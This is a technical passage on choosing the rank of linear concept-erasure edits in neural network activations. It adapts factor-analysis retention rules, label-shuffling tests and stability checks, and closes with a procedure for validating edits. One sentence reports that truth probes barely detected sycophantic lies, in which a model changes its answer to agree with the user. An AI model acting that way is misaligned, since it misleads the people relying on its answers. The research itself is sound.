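**Parallel analysis**, which Horn proposed in 1965, compares each eigenvalue with what chance would produce. The analyst generates many random data sets with the same numbers of people and variables as the real data and computes their eigenvalues. The threshold for the first real eigenvalue is the average or, more often now, the 95th percentile of the first random eigenvalues, and later thresholds are set the same way. A common variant shuffles each column of the real data separately, which destroys the correlations but keeps each variable's distribution.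 The analyst keeps components until an eigenvalue does not exceed its threshold. In the example, 3.0 and 1.5 exceed their thresholds but 1.05 does not, so parallel analysis keeps two components.

**Minimum average partial test.** For each m, Velicer's test removes the first m components from the variables and averages the squared correlations between what is left. It keeps the m with the lowest average. In the earlier example of eight school tests, two tests of the same ability correlate at 0.64 and two tests of different abilities at 0.32. The average squared correlation is 0.234 at the start, 0.132 after removing one component and 0.048 after removing two. The rule keeps two components, since removing a third raises the average to about 0.1. The average rises because the third component mostly reflects differences between individual tests.

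**Information criteria.** The analyst fits models with different numbers of factors and picks the one that best balances fit and complexity, using a penalty such as the ones in AIC and BIC, described earlier.

### How accurate the rules are

Zwick and Velicer's 1986 simulation did the most to establish parallel analysis. They built 48 population correlation matrices that varied in the number of variables, the number of factors, the size of the loadings and the complexity of the pattern, and drew 480 samples from them. They compared parallel analysis with Kaiser's rule, the scree test, Velicer's test and a significance test of model fit, and found parallel analysis consistently accurate. Dobriban and Owen report in *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2019) that about 65% of its errors were overestimates of the number of factors.

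Pearson, Mundfrom and Piccone (2013) ran a much larger simulation in *A Comparison of Ten Methods for Determining the Number of Factors*. Their 216,000 samples had one to six factors, four to twelve variables per factor, and 200 or 500 people. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each rule's count was right, too low or too high.

| Rule | Correct | Too few | Too many |
|---|---|---|---|
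| Eigenvalue above one | 78.6 | 4.1 | 17.3 |
| Automated scree test | 64.3 | 2.3 | 33.4 |
| Parallel analysis, full correlation matrix | 80.6 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| Parallel analysis, shared variance only | 94.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Minimum average partial | 90.9 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| AIC | 85.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| BIC | 93.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 |

Pearson and colleagues found that parallel analysis almost never overestimated the number of factors, which seems to directly contradict the 1986 result. The threshold probably explains much of the difference. They used the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues, while Horn's original version used the average, which retains more factors that arise by chance. The higher threshold is better for an editor who considers removing too many dimensions worse than removing too few.

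The averages also hide large differences between conditions. With six factors, twelve variables per factor, 200 people and some weakly related variables, Kaiser's rule kept an average of 7.1 factors too many, while Velicer's test was almost exactly right. With four variables per factor, Kaiser's rule kept 0.2 factors too few on average, Velicer's test 1.5 too few, and parallel analysis on the full matrix 1.8 too few.

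Parallel analysis works particularly poorly when factors have few variables and correlate strongly. In an example from Braeken and van Assen, two factors correlate at 0.6, and each has four variables with loadings of 0.4. The second factor is real, but its population eigenvalue is only 1.10, which is lower than random data from 100 people typically produce.

Accuracy also depends heavily on sample size. Davey and Dai (2020), in *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms*, simulated yes-or-no variables with one to ten components. Parallel analysis found the right number of components in 87.8% of samples overall, compared with 73.3% for Kaiser's rule. It was right at least 95% of the time in all 36 conditions with 1,000 people, in 31 conditions with 250 people, and in only 14 with 100 people.

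The rules can disagree widely on real data. *Teaching Software Metrology* (Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues, 2024) analysed 21 measures of about 1,000 pieces of code from the Apache Maven project. The measures covered six properties, such as size and how much one piece of code depends on others. Kaiser's rule gave five factors, the scree plot gave anywhere from two to seven, and parallel analysis gave 21, as many as there were measures.

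Ralph and colleagues attribute the 21 factors to parallel analysis's tendency to overestimate the number of factors in large data sets. The version they used also contributed, because it analyzes only shared variance, so later eigenvalues can be negative, and it counts every factor whose eigenvalue is above the random average. The last factor passed with an eigenvalue of −0.178 because the random average was −0.201. Eight of the 21 factors had negative eigenvalues, although no factor can explain a negative amount of variance. Ralph and colleagues first tried seven factors, found that one had only two measures, and settled on the six they had expected from theory.

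The rules can also disagree in the other direction. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analyses AI models' scores on six benchmarks. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, so Kaiser's rule would keep a second factor, but this eigenvalue was below the threshold of 1.92 from shuffled data.

### Why a large factor can hide smaller ones

Shuffling the columns of a data set destroys the correlations but preserves each variable's variance, including the part that came from real factors. Parallel analysis then treats all of that variance as noise. If one factor is very large, the noise estimate is far too high and smaller factors fail the test, a problem Dobriban calls shadowing.

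Suppose 500 people take 125 tests, and one general ability explains 80% of the variance in each test. Shuffled data have a top eigenvalue of about (1 + √0.25)² = 2.25. But the true noise has only a fifth of the variance, so its top eigenvalue is about 0.45. Parallel analysis would reject a second ability with an eigenvalue of 1.5 because it is below 2.25, even though it is well above 0.45.

The third component in the six-variable example may be another case. The first two components explain 4.5 of the 6 units of variance, leaving an average of 0.375 for each of the other four. The third eigenvalue, 1.05, is nearly three times that average. Braeken and van Assen's own rule lowers each threshold to match the remaining variance, though never below one, and it would also keep the third component, so Kaiser's rule may have been right to keep it, but by luck.

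*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2019) gives the first rigorous account of when parallel analysis works. When there are many variables and each factor affects more than a few of them, parallel analysis selects the factors that rise clearly above the noise and misses those below it. Shuffling turns a factor's pattern into something that resembles weak noise, so the shuffled data show how strong the real noise is. This is encouraging for neural networks because their layers have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

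Dobriban and Owen's deterministic parallel analysis replaces the shuffling with a calculation. For large data sets, it uses random matrix theory to predict the largest noise eigenvalue from the variances of the variables and the ratio of variables to observations, and takes this prediction as its threshold. It gives the same answer every time and ran 10 to 15 times faster than the shuffled version in their tests.

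The calculation alone doesn't prevent shadowing. In a simulation with 500 observations, 300 variables and two factors, the deterministic method found both factors until the larger one was about five times as strong as the smaller. At about seven times, it consistently missed the smaller one. Dobriban and Owen's remedy is deflation, which subtracts each accepted factor from the data and recalculates the threshold before testing the next. A further version accepts a factor only if the data allow an accurate estimate of its direction.

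These choices had enormous effects on genetic data from 1,043 people with 9,730 variants each:

| Method | Factors kept |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | 212 |
| Deterministic version | 122 |
| Deterministic version with deflation | 1,042 |
| Deflation, accurately estimated directions only | 4 |

With deflation alone, each accepted factor lowered the threshold enough to admit the next, until no factors were left. Dobriban and Owen consider four factors a conservative estimate, since plots showed clear structure in at least the first eight components, but they think 122 and 212 are far more factors than anyone could estimate well. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still describes existing versions of parallel analysis as sensitive to large signals.

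The strictest version is the most useful for editing, because a direction can be real but so poorly estimated that deleting it mostly removes other information.

### Retention rules on embeddings

Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, applied retention rules to vectors from language models. They took a personality questionnaire that measures five traits with 50 statements, such as "I am the life of the party", and used a model to turn each statement into a vector of 4,096 numbers. They then factor-analysed the similarities between the vectors instead of the correlations between people's answers.

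Parallel analysis and a network-based method both found five factors. Kaiser's rule and Braeken and van Assen's rule found six, and an entropy-based index found two. The analysis of the vectors involves no respondents, so Yanitski and Westbury used random vectors of the same length for the random comparison. Vector length therefore serves as the sample size, and the first threshold fell from 1.50 with 1,024 numbers per statement to 1.23 with 4,096.

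The match with theory is weaker evidence than it seems. Parallel analysis gave three factors for the smallest of three related models, four for the middle one and five for the largest. Yanitski and Westbury chose the largest partly because it gave five. Only three of those five factors corresponded mainly to one trait, and the other two mixed extraversion with agreeableness.

Shadowing probably affected the count as well. The first eigenvalue was 29.63 out of a total of 50, because all the statements resembled each other to some extent. The others therefore average about 0.42. A threshold scaled to the remaining variance would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2, and at least ten eigenvalues exceed that. Yanitski and Westbury also found that the five factors left shared structure unexplained.

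The study shows that the rules run on such vectors without much adaptation. But it uses them to count the themes in a set of sentences. Someone editing a concept out of a network needs to know how many directions that one labelled concept occupies, and a rule that ignores the labels can't determine this.

### Shuffling the concept labels

Parallel analysis suggests a procedure that does use the labels. It is an inference from the logic of the rule, and nobody appears to have tested it for this purpose. The natural place to apply it is the cross-covariance matrix C, whose columns show how each class's mean activation differs from the overall mean. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compare this matrix with four other ways of finding a concept's subspace, and they take all the directions its columns span. A retention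 rule could drop those that are probably noise:

1. Compute C from the centred activations and the labels, and find its singular values.
2. Shuffle the labels among the inputs, leaving the activations alone, and compute the singular values again.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the first singular values, the second and so on.
4. Keep the leading directions whose real singular values exceed these thresholds, stop at the first failure, and delete the directions kept.

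Horn's method breaks the correlations between variables, but a test for choosing the rank of an edit has to preserve them, because the coordinates of an activation are correlated for many reasons unrelated to the concept. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) discusses the same choice for word vectors. Shuffling each coordinate destroys all the correlations. Simulating data with the same correlations requires estimating them, and the estimate is biased when there are only slightly more examples than dimensions. Shuffling the labels preserves the correlations without having to estimate them.

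The procedure would help most with the earlier case of three class means that lie on a line, where sampling error raises the estimated rank from one to two. Suppose the means are 5 units apart along the line in a layer of width 768, with 1,000 inputs per class and a noise variance of 1 in every direction. The first singular value is then about 2.4. With K equally common classes and n inputs, chance alone produces singular values of about

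√(d / (Kn)) = √(768 / 9,000) ≈ 0.29,

and that is the size of the second one. Shuffling gives thresholds of roughly 0.32 and 0.30, so the rule would usually keep one direction.

The shuffled-label test would keep the false second direction more than 5% of the time. When the labels are shuffled, both singular values arise by chance, and the second is the smaller of the two. With the real labels, only the second arises by chance, so the threshold for it is a little too low. Ordinary parallel analysis has a similar flaw, because all its thresholds assume that the data contain no factors.

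A coordinate with a large variance can also cause a new form of shadowing, even if it is unrelated to the concept. If its standard deviation is 50, chance will often give it a sizeable covariance with the shuffled labels. That raises the first threshold to about 1.3, enough to hide a real class difference with a singular value of 1. Whitening the activations first, as LEACE does, would put all directions on the same scale. But whitening requires many more inputs than dimensions, because otherwise almost any labels correlate strongly with some direction.

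The other retention rules transfer less well. Kaiser's threshold of one depends on each variable having a variance of 1, but covariances with labels have no fixed scale, because doubling the activations doubles every singular value. Velicer's test works because removing too many components makes the average correlation rise again. Deleting more directions never makes a concept easier to predict with the best linear probe, so probe performance has no such turning point. An information criterion could compare models in which the class means span one, two or more dimensions. For twelve classes in a layer of width 768, moving from one dimension to two adds 776 parameters, so with 10,000 inputs BIC would improve only if twice the log-likelihood rose by more than about 7,100.

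### Why two classes leave nothing to choose

With two classes, the cross-covariance matrix has only one singular value above zero, so the rule can return only zero or one. Jin and colleagues note that the same limit applies to any concept coded as a single number. An editor therefore can't use the rule to choose between removing one direction and removing 35 for gender, or between one and 96 for parity in a small network.

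A result of zero would mean that the difference between the class means is no larger than chance would produce, so the editor should collect more data before deleting anything.

With more than two classes, the rule can only reduce the rank below K − 1, and a rank of K − 1 is already enough for linear guardedness. The saving is often small. For 45 part-of-speech tags, the rule saves at most 43 dimensions, by choosing a rank of 1 instead of 44, and deleting 43 random directions barely affects BERT. The rule would matter more for concepts such as a speaker's identity, which can have hundreds of classes.

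The answer would also depend on the amount of data. True class means almost never lie exactly in a smaller subspace, so with enough inputs nearly all K − 1 directions would pass. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) illustrates this with a related test, which shuffles labels to check for dependence left after an edit. With the same edit each time on one set of tweets, the test found dependence in none of 20 samples of 1,000, 4 of 20 samples of 2,000, and 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. A rule based on chance estimates how many directions can be detected in a given sample. As with factor analysis, that may not be the number that serves the edit's purpose.

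### What the two random comparisons test

Erasure researchers already use a random comparison, the random-subspace control, and it is easy to mistake it for a version of parallel analysis.

| | Shuffled labels | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| What varies at random | Which label goes with which input | Which directions the editor deletes |
| What the researcher measures | The link between activations and concept | The network's performance after the edit |
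| What a clear difference shows | The directions carry information about the concept | Deleting them does more harm than deleting arbitrary ones |

A direction can pass one test and fail the other. If the network encodes a concept strongly but never uses it, the direction passes the shuffled-label test, but deleting it does no more harm than deleting a random direction. A direction that matches the labels only by chance may also be one of the few the network relies on most. Deleting it would then do far more harm than deleting a random direction, and a researcher who hadn't run the shuffled-label test could wrongly conclude that the network depends on the concept.

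### What erasure researchers use instead

Shao and colleagues' rule for spectral attribute removal, described earlier, comes closest to a retention rule. But the user sets the ratio of singular values at which it stops, and the rule includes no estimate of the ratio that would arise by chance.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a cumulative threshold, choosing the smallest number of directions whose singular values add up to a set share of the total. It applies the threshold to the harmless knowledge the method is meant to protect, not to the concept it removes. Psychologists also know this kind of rule, and its weakness is that the number of directions kept depends on the share chosen. In the six-variable example, the first two eigenvalues make up 75% of the total and the first three 92.5%, so a 70% threshold keeps two components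 and a 90% threshold keeps three.

Most others try a range of ranks and compare the results. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) does this for edits that remove an unwanted influence from document vectors without using labels for it. On a collection in three languages, deleting one principal component left a linear probe with an AUC of 0.906, and deleting two reduced it to 0.634. The share of searches that found the right document among the top ten results rose from 89.7% to 96.8%. Deleting many more components erased little more and made the searches worse. If the unwanted influence was mainly language, the K − 1 formula would also give a rank of two, since there are three classes.

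On a set of US Supreme Court documents, raising the rank helped but never came close to matching a LEACE edit fitted with the labels. The sweep over ranks couldn't show whether the edit still removed too few directions or was removing the wrong ones. Where labels exist, shuffling them could help distinguish these cases by showing which deleted directions are linked to the concept more strongly than expected by chance.

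## Whether a chosen rank holds on new data

Whatever the method, a rank chosen on one set of examples may not hold on new data, for three reasons that each have a different remedy. The method may choose a different rank on the new data, or the same rank but a different subspace. Even if both stay the same, the edit may fail on a kind of data that the first set didn't represent.

### When the number changes

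Bollmann, Heene and colleagues (2015), in *What can the Real World do for simulation studies?*, measured the first kind of instability on real test scores. They treated 11,724 people's answers to a 30-scale personality inventory as the whole population, then drew 1,000 random samples at each of six sizes. The table covers four of those sizes and the full data.

| People | Parallel analysis finds five factors | Average number from AIC | Average number from BIC |
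|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.2% of samples | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| 200 | 91.2% | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 100% | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| All 11,724 | Yes | 29 | 22 |

AIC and BIC kept selecting more factors because the scales have small correlations that five factors don't explain. When Bollmann and colleagues simulated data without these correlations, AIC selected five factors in 99% of samples. When they added the correlations, it did so in only 14%. With more data, AIC selects additional factors to account for these minor influences, which can help with prediction, but the number of factors keeps rising as the sample grows.

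The number of rounds before iterative erasure stops can also rise with the number of examples. In Jin and colleagues' simulation of recoded angles, with a = 1, the average was 1.85 rounds with 500 examples, 2.95 with 1,000 and 5.75 with 4,000, although the guarding rank was two throughout.

The chosen number of dimensions can also be stable across samples and still be wrong. Velicer's test gave one factor for an intelligence test designed to measure three abilities, in 99.4% of samples of 100 people and in every larger sample. It also gave one factor for nearly all the data that Bollmann and colleagues simulated with three factors.

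### When the direction changes

For a concept with two classes, mean projection and LEACE always remove one direction, but which direction they remove can change with the data. To measure how much this matters, Jin and colleagues generated activations with 1,024 independent, normally distributed coordinates and labelled each activation by whether its first coordinate was positive. Deleting that coordinate removes the concept completely, so the guarding rank is one.

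They then treated the direction as unknown and estimated it by mean projection from a sample. They deleted the estimated direction, trained a new probe on 2,000 other examples and tested it on 2,000 more. The last column of the table gives their results. The middle column gives how much of the squared distance between the class means should remain after the edit, according to a calculation.

| Examples used to fit the edit | Squared mean difference left | Refitted probe's AUC |
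|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 45% | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 29% | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 17% | 0.572 |
| True direction known | 0% | 0.499 |

The calculation uses the formula

share left ≈ (4d/n) / (δ² + 4d/n),

where n is the number of examples, δ is the true distance between the class means (about 1.6 here) and the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction. With 100 examples, chance differences across 1,024 coordinates swamp the real one, so the edit deletes a direction that has little to do with the concept. Even the figure for 8,000 examples flatters the edit, because the probe had limited data too. An ideal linear probe would score about 0.69.

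An AUC of 0.754 after deleting one direction does not mean that the concept has a second, even if deleting another direction fitted on new examples helps. Suppose an editor fits one direction on 4,000 examples and deletes it, then fits a second on another 4,000 and deletes that too. By the same formula, the two deletions together leave 17% of the squared difference, exactly what deleting one direction fitted on all 8,000 would leave. The second deletion helps only because it uses new data, and it removes an extra dimension.

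Deleting more directions without new data does very little. In this simulation, an editor with 100 examples would have to delete about 840 more directions to match what 8,000 examples achieve with one. Improving the estimate of the first direction works much better. Reducing the remainder to 5% would take about 31,000 examples.

Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in V-JEPA 2's activations for the kinds of hand photographs and touch videos described earlier, using LEACE with a stabilised estimate of the covariance matrix. For the photographs, the refitted probe's AUC fell from 0.876 with 100 fitting examples to 0.647 with 6,000. For the videos, it fell from 0.927 with 100 examples to 0.626 with 4,000.

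### Measuring how well two solutions agree

Psychologists compare factors from two samples with Tucker's congruence coefficient,

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² · Σbᵢ²),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the loadings of variable i in the two solutions. This is the cosine between the two loading vectors. For loadings of (0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3), it is 0.98.

*Sample Size in Factor Analysis* (MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues, 2001) reports Tucker's guidelines for interpreting the coefficient. The last column below adds what the same cosine would mean for an edit if one vector were the true concept direction and the editor deleted the other.

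| Congruence of at least | Tucker's description | Squared length the edit leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Excellent | 4% or less |
| 0.92 | Good | Up to 15% |
| 0.82 | Borderline | Up to 33% |
| 0.68 | Poor | Up to 54% |

The coefficient can also be used for concept erasure, but probably with stricter thresholds, because a match that psychologists would call good can leave enough of a strong concept for a probe to detect.

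MacCallum and colleagues measured how closely factors from 7,200 simulated samples matched the population factors (their congruence). The share of each variable's variance that the factors explained accounted for 42% of the variation in congruence, and sample size accounted for 27%. The factor model's lack of fit to the population accounted for only 1%. This is encouraging for people who edit networks, because their models of a network are never exactly right, but it also means that weak concepts need many more examples.

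An editor doesn't know the true direction, but can fit one direction on each half of the data and calculate the cosine r between them. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, removing either of these directions leaves about 1 − r of the squared mean difference, and removing a direction fitted on all the data leaves about (1 − r)/(1 + r). The second expression is a rearrangement of the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict the reliability of a whole test from the correlation between its halves. In the simulation above, two halves of 4,000 should have a cosine of about 0.71, so 29% of the squared mean difference should remain with a direction from one half and 17% with a direction from all the data, as in the table.

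Comparing directions one by one doesn't work for edits that remove more than one direction, because two sets of directions can differ while spanning the same subspace. MacCallum and colleagues handled a similar problem by rotating each sample's factors towards the population's before comparing them. Principal angles make this rotation unnecessary. If the columns of U are one edit's directions and the columns of V are the other's, and each set is orthonormal, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles. The first is the largest cosine between any direction in one subspace and any in the other. The second is the largest among directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on.

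For example, suppose one edit deletes the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another deletes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosines are 1 and 0.6. Both edits completely remove (1, 0, 0), but the second leaves 64% of the squared length of any vector along (0, 1, 0).

The angles between subspaces depend on the coordinates, so Jin and colleagues compare subspaces only after applying one common rescaling to all the data. Large subspaces also overlap by chance. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of k/d, which is 0.34 for 264 dimensions of a 768-dimensional BERT layer.

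High agreement between selections doesn't show that an edit works. On the touch videos, Jin and colleagues selected the 50 coordinates that best predicted touching. On average, two selections shared 84% of the coordinates that appeared in either one. Replacing the 50 selected coordinates with their averages lowered an existing probe's AUC by 0.052 more than replacing 50 random coordinates did, but the difference was only 0.001 for a refitted probe.

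### What splitting the data costs

Researchers often explore the factors in one random half of their data and confirm them in the other. *Evaluation of the Split-Data Strategy in Factor Analysis* (Zhou, 2022) compared this practice with using the whole sample for both steps. The simulation had 144 conditions with 1,000 samples each. The table shows how often both steps supported the correct number of factors, as a range across conditions. The rows for three factors leave out the hardest conditions, which combined weak loadings with strongly correlated factors.

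| | Whole sample | Split sample |
|---|---|---|
| One factor, 200 people | 71–95% | 55–84% |
| One factor, 1,000 people | 87–96% | 86–95% |
| Three factors, 200 people | 37–94% | 18–89% |
| Three factors, 1,000 people | 75–95% | 70–93% |

Splitting did worse because each step had only half the people. But Zhou always fitted the correct model in the confirmation step, so the simulation didn't measure the main benefit of splitting, which is catching a wrong model that fits one sample by chance. The simulation is therefore only weak evidence that researchers shouldn't split their data, though it is good evidence that splitting has a drawback.

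An editor has little choice but to test an edit on data that wasn't used to fit it. After an edit has equalised the class means in a sample, a linear probe trained on that sample learns weights of zero and gets an AUC of exactly 0.5, however badly the edit does elsewhere. Zhou suggests dividing the data into several parts and rotating their roles, so that less data has to be set aside for testing. After the check, the editor can refit the edit on all the examples except a final test set, which should give a slightly better edit than the ones tested because it uses more data.

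Zhou also points out that random halves share the flaws of the data they come from. If a data set contains only one kind of statement, or mixes groups that behave differently, splitting it at random won't reveal the problem.

### Leaks within subgroups

Ravfogel and colleagues recognised that an edit can guard gender across a whole set of biographies while leaving it readable among nurses. Suppose nurses and surgeons are equally common, and women make up 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons. After an edit, one coordinate has these values:

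| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Surgeons | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The average is 0.8 for both women and men, so gender is linearly guarded overall. But among nurses, a threshold at 1.3 separates women from men perfectly.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable when a two-class task and a two-class concept are associated. If an edit gives the concept's two classes the same overall mean but keeps the task's class means different, the concept's classes must still have different means within at least one task class. In the example, the professions' means differ by 1 and the share of nurses differs by 0.6 between women and men, so the gap between women and men within each profession must be 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. Deleting more directions can't remove this gap without also removing profession.

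This is why Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender classifier on a single profession. Training this way pushes the edit towards hiding gender within every profession, but their method takes many rounds.

He and colleagues use a version of LEACE that, in one step, sets the covariance between the activations and the concept to zero within each task class. With two task classes, this removes at most two dimensions, and the editor can apply the edit to new inputs without knowing their class. For gender in 28 professions, it would remove at most 28 dimensions, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers.

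Fitting within classes gives up overall guardedness. In the example, it would leave all nurses at 1 and all surgeons at 0, so anyone who reads the profession can guess gender correctly 80% of the time. That may be acceptable for a hospital that shares data for diagnosis, since it already accepts whatever the diagnosis reveals, but not for an employer that doesn't want profession to reveal gender.

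He and colleagues tested both kinds of edit on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces and on 19,237 chest X-rays. The X-ray task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. After ordinary LEACE, a probe given only the edited activations predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone would, so the edit would pass a common privacy check. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

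The within-class edit recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost after LEACE. Its leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's, so its main advantage here was more accurate diagnosis rather than less leakage. The edit may hide less of the concept when a group is small. Only 170 of the X-rays show a tube without a collapsed lung, and the activations have 768 dimensions, so the estimated direction for that group is likely to be inaccurate.

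### Edits that fail on another dataset

An edit can also hide a concept in one dataset but leave it readable in another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Most sets had about 1,200 statements.

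Ying and colleagues found that deleting truth for one of five kinds of statement did not delete it for the other four. Before any edit, a probe trained on one kind had worked well on the others, suggesting a single shared direction for truth. But after they fitted LEACE to one kind and trained new probes, accuracy fell to chance on that kind and remained perfect on each of the others.

A probe transfers to a second kind of statement if one direction works for both kinds, but an edit transfers only if no other direction works for the second kind. Probe transfer is therefore weak evidence that an edit will transfer. After deleting directions that several kinds of statement shared, Ying and colleagues could still find directions that worked well for one kind and hardly at all for the rest.

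They also found that the ordinary cosine between two probes' weights explained 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's data, while a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test activations explained 98%. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data, so the thousands of dimensions along which the activations hardly vary have little effect on it. Anyone editing the network still has to test the edit itself on the second dataset.

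If it fails there, the editor can fit it to each dataset's class differences, which takes at most five dimensions here by the earlier m(K − 1) formula. But that covers only the kinds of statement the editor has collected. Probes trained on the ordinary true and false statements did barely better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

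### A procedure for checking an edit

The following procedure combines practices from these studies, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. **Divide the data by source.** Put all the examples from one person, document or video in the same part, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising the source.
2. **Fit the edit on the first part.** Choose the rank there too.
3. **Train new probes on the second part,** after applying the edit.
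4. **Test the probes once on the third part,** both overall and within each task class. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on every other dataset the edit should cover.
5. **Repeat everything on new splits,** recording the chosen rank, the principal angles between the edits and the probes' scores.
6. **Repeat with half as many fitting examples,** to see whether the remaining information depends on sample size.

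He and colleagues separate the data in this way, grouping images by patient or by person. *MANCE* (2026), which introduces a nonlinear erasure method, divides 12,000 examples into 7,200 for fitting the edit, 2,400 for deciding when to stop training the probes and 2,400 for the final test. Testing only once is difficult. Jin and colleagues disclose that they evaluated 1,865 configurations on the official test sets during their research, and they treat those results as descriptive only.

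Step 3 should include more than one kind of probe. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports that after an edit on one set of tweets, a four-layer network recovered the concept with 52.9% accuracy, close to the 50.1% from guessing, but a method that copies the labels of the most similar examples reached 57.3%.

Bootstrap resampling, which draws examples with replacement, is a convenient way to repeat the check. The editor has to split the data into fitting and test parts before resampling, or copies of one example can end up in both. The editor should also draw whole sources rather than single examples.

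The pattern of results suggests what to do next:

| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen rank varies | Some directions are barely stronger than chance | Report the spread and collect more data |
| The rank is stable, but the directions vary and less of the concept remains with more data | The editor has estimated the directions poorly | Fit the same rank on more examples |
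| Rank and directions are stable, but probes succeed within a class or on another dataset | Differences between groups cancel in the pooled data | Fit the edit within each group |
| Linear probes fail everywhere, but nonlinear ones succeed | The concept remains in a nonlinear form | Try a different kind of edit |

A report on an edit for a concept with four classes might then state that the rule chose two dimensions in 71 of 100 resamples, three in 24 and one in 5. Readers would learn much more from these counts than from "the rank is two", especially alongside the probes' scores at each rank.
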